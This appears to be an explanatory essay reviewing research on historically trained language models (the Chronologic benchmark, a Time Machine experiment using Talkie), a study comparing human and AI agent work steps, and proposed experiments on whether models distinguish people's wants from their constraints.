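In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can write from a particular point of view between 1831 and 1930. Their benchmark, released in September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 texts. Each question describes a writer or a publication. In one question, the model has to say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The historian credited Indians themselves, whereas a British commission of 1882 had given Macaulay much of the credit.

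Talkie did best when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, but modern models did far better when they had to write the answers. On questions that required a passage or a line of dialogue, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, compared with 32.9 for Talkie. Authentic answers would average 90 on this scale. The modern models tended to exaggerate how different the past was, for example by portraying women as too pious.

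These models do respond to the circumstances in the question. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score on the same kind of question fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that it can adjust its writing to a place, a period and an occupation. But moving a writer from 1922 to 1882 changes the available technology, the law and people's values all at once, so the result does not show that the model can change one and hold the others fixed. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 book on manners and measuring how the probability a model gives it varies with the period, nationality and type of book. They think no model is yet accurate enough for this. They also caution that a model of old texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

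In *Time Machine Experiments*, also from September 2026, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used Talkie to study people's beliefs about the past. They randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted how the model would complete sentences, such as one about whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good.

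At first, both groups thought that people had valued these things more in the past. After talking to Talkie, participants on average lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 and no longer saw a moral decline. The gap between their ratings of past and present narrowed by 0.79 points more than in the other group. Participants who used Talkie also lowered their opinion of how well people in the past had lived up to their values, but the difference between the groups was smaller, at 0.61 points.

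So participants used what people had published to draw conclusions about what they had *wanted*. An author in 1930 might have judged the married woman's job "bad" because he believed that wives belong at home or that scarce jobs should go to families with no other income, and readers can't tell which from the verdict alone. Yakura and colleagues say their experiment does not establish what people in 1930 believed, because the surviving record favours people who could write and had connections to institutions. A servant who salted the meat in 1850 was much less likely to publish anything than the employer who ate it. The experiment also measured opinions only minutes after the conversation, and the two models differed in size and style as well as in their cutoff dates.

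### Do AI agents keep steps that only humans need?

Work procedures also reflect the limits of the people who follow them. A clerk may write figures down because nobody can hold 50 numbers in mind. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) might imitate that step without needing it.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared recordings of 48 human workers with those of four agents on 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo. The humans and agents shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. This is weak evidence that the agents copied human habits, because many steps follow from the task itself, such as reading the data before making a chart of it. The agents carried out the steps differently, writing programs for almost everything, even visual design, where people mostly used menus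 and a mouse.

People often reread the instructions in the middle of a long task, and the agents did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that people do this because they can't remember every detail, but that it may also keep them from making false assumptions about the next step. If it does, the agents skipped a step they needed. Some of the agents' errors, such as grouping data by date when nobody had asked for that, did come from misreading the instructions.

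The study did not identify which steps existed only because of human limits, so it cannot show how often agents keep those steps. Its agents used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may behave differently. In a better test, researchers would record people doing a task with and without an artificial limit, such as a screen that shows only ten rows of a table. They would then give an agent the recordings made under the limit and see whether it still worked in batches of ten when it could read the whole table.

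### A direct test

A similar experiment could test whether language models separate wants from constraints. Researchers would simulate two groups of households, one that salts meat only to preserve it (*u* = 5, *t* = 0) and one that salts it only for the taste (*u* = 0, *t* = 4), and generate diaries for each. They would train a model from scratch on each set of diaries, so that neither model had read about refrigerators. Then they would use the diaries' vocabulary to describe a cupboard in which plain meat keeps as long as salted meat, and ask each model to continue a diary. As with the refrigerator, the correct rates of salting are 50% for the first group and 98% for the second.

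The diaries would come in four versions, with or without hard frosts and with or without stated reasons for salting. In the version with neither, the two groups' diaries would be statistically identical, so the models should give the same answer for both groups and be wrong about at least one. If adding frosts or reasons made the answers differ in the right direction, the models would have learned more than how often people salted meat. Researchers could also make frosts rarer to find out how much evidence models need to learn the difference through next-word prediction.

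The same test on real history would use Talkie or TypewriterLM and inventions that spread after their cutoff dates. It would have to include both customs that survived an invention and customs that died out, because a model that always predicts continuation would be right about the survivors by accident. Talkie's developers have also released a model with the same design trained on modern web text, offered for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. The modern model's training text could include the outcomes, so its answers would help show whether the questions were clear. But a custom may survive because people came to like it after years of needing it, so real outcomes are an imperfect guide to what people wanted at the start.

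Nobody seems to have run either version. Yakura and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a related experiment that would continue training two copies of a 1930 model on text up to 1950, one with the Second World War in it and one without. This would not by itself separate people's wants from their constraints, because the war changed both.
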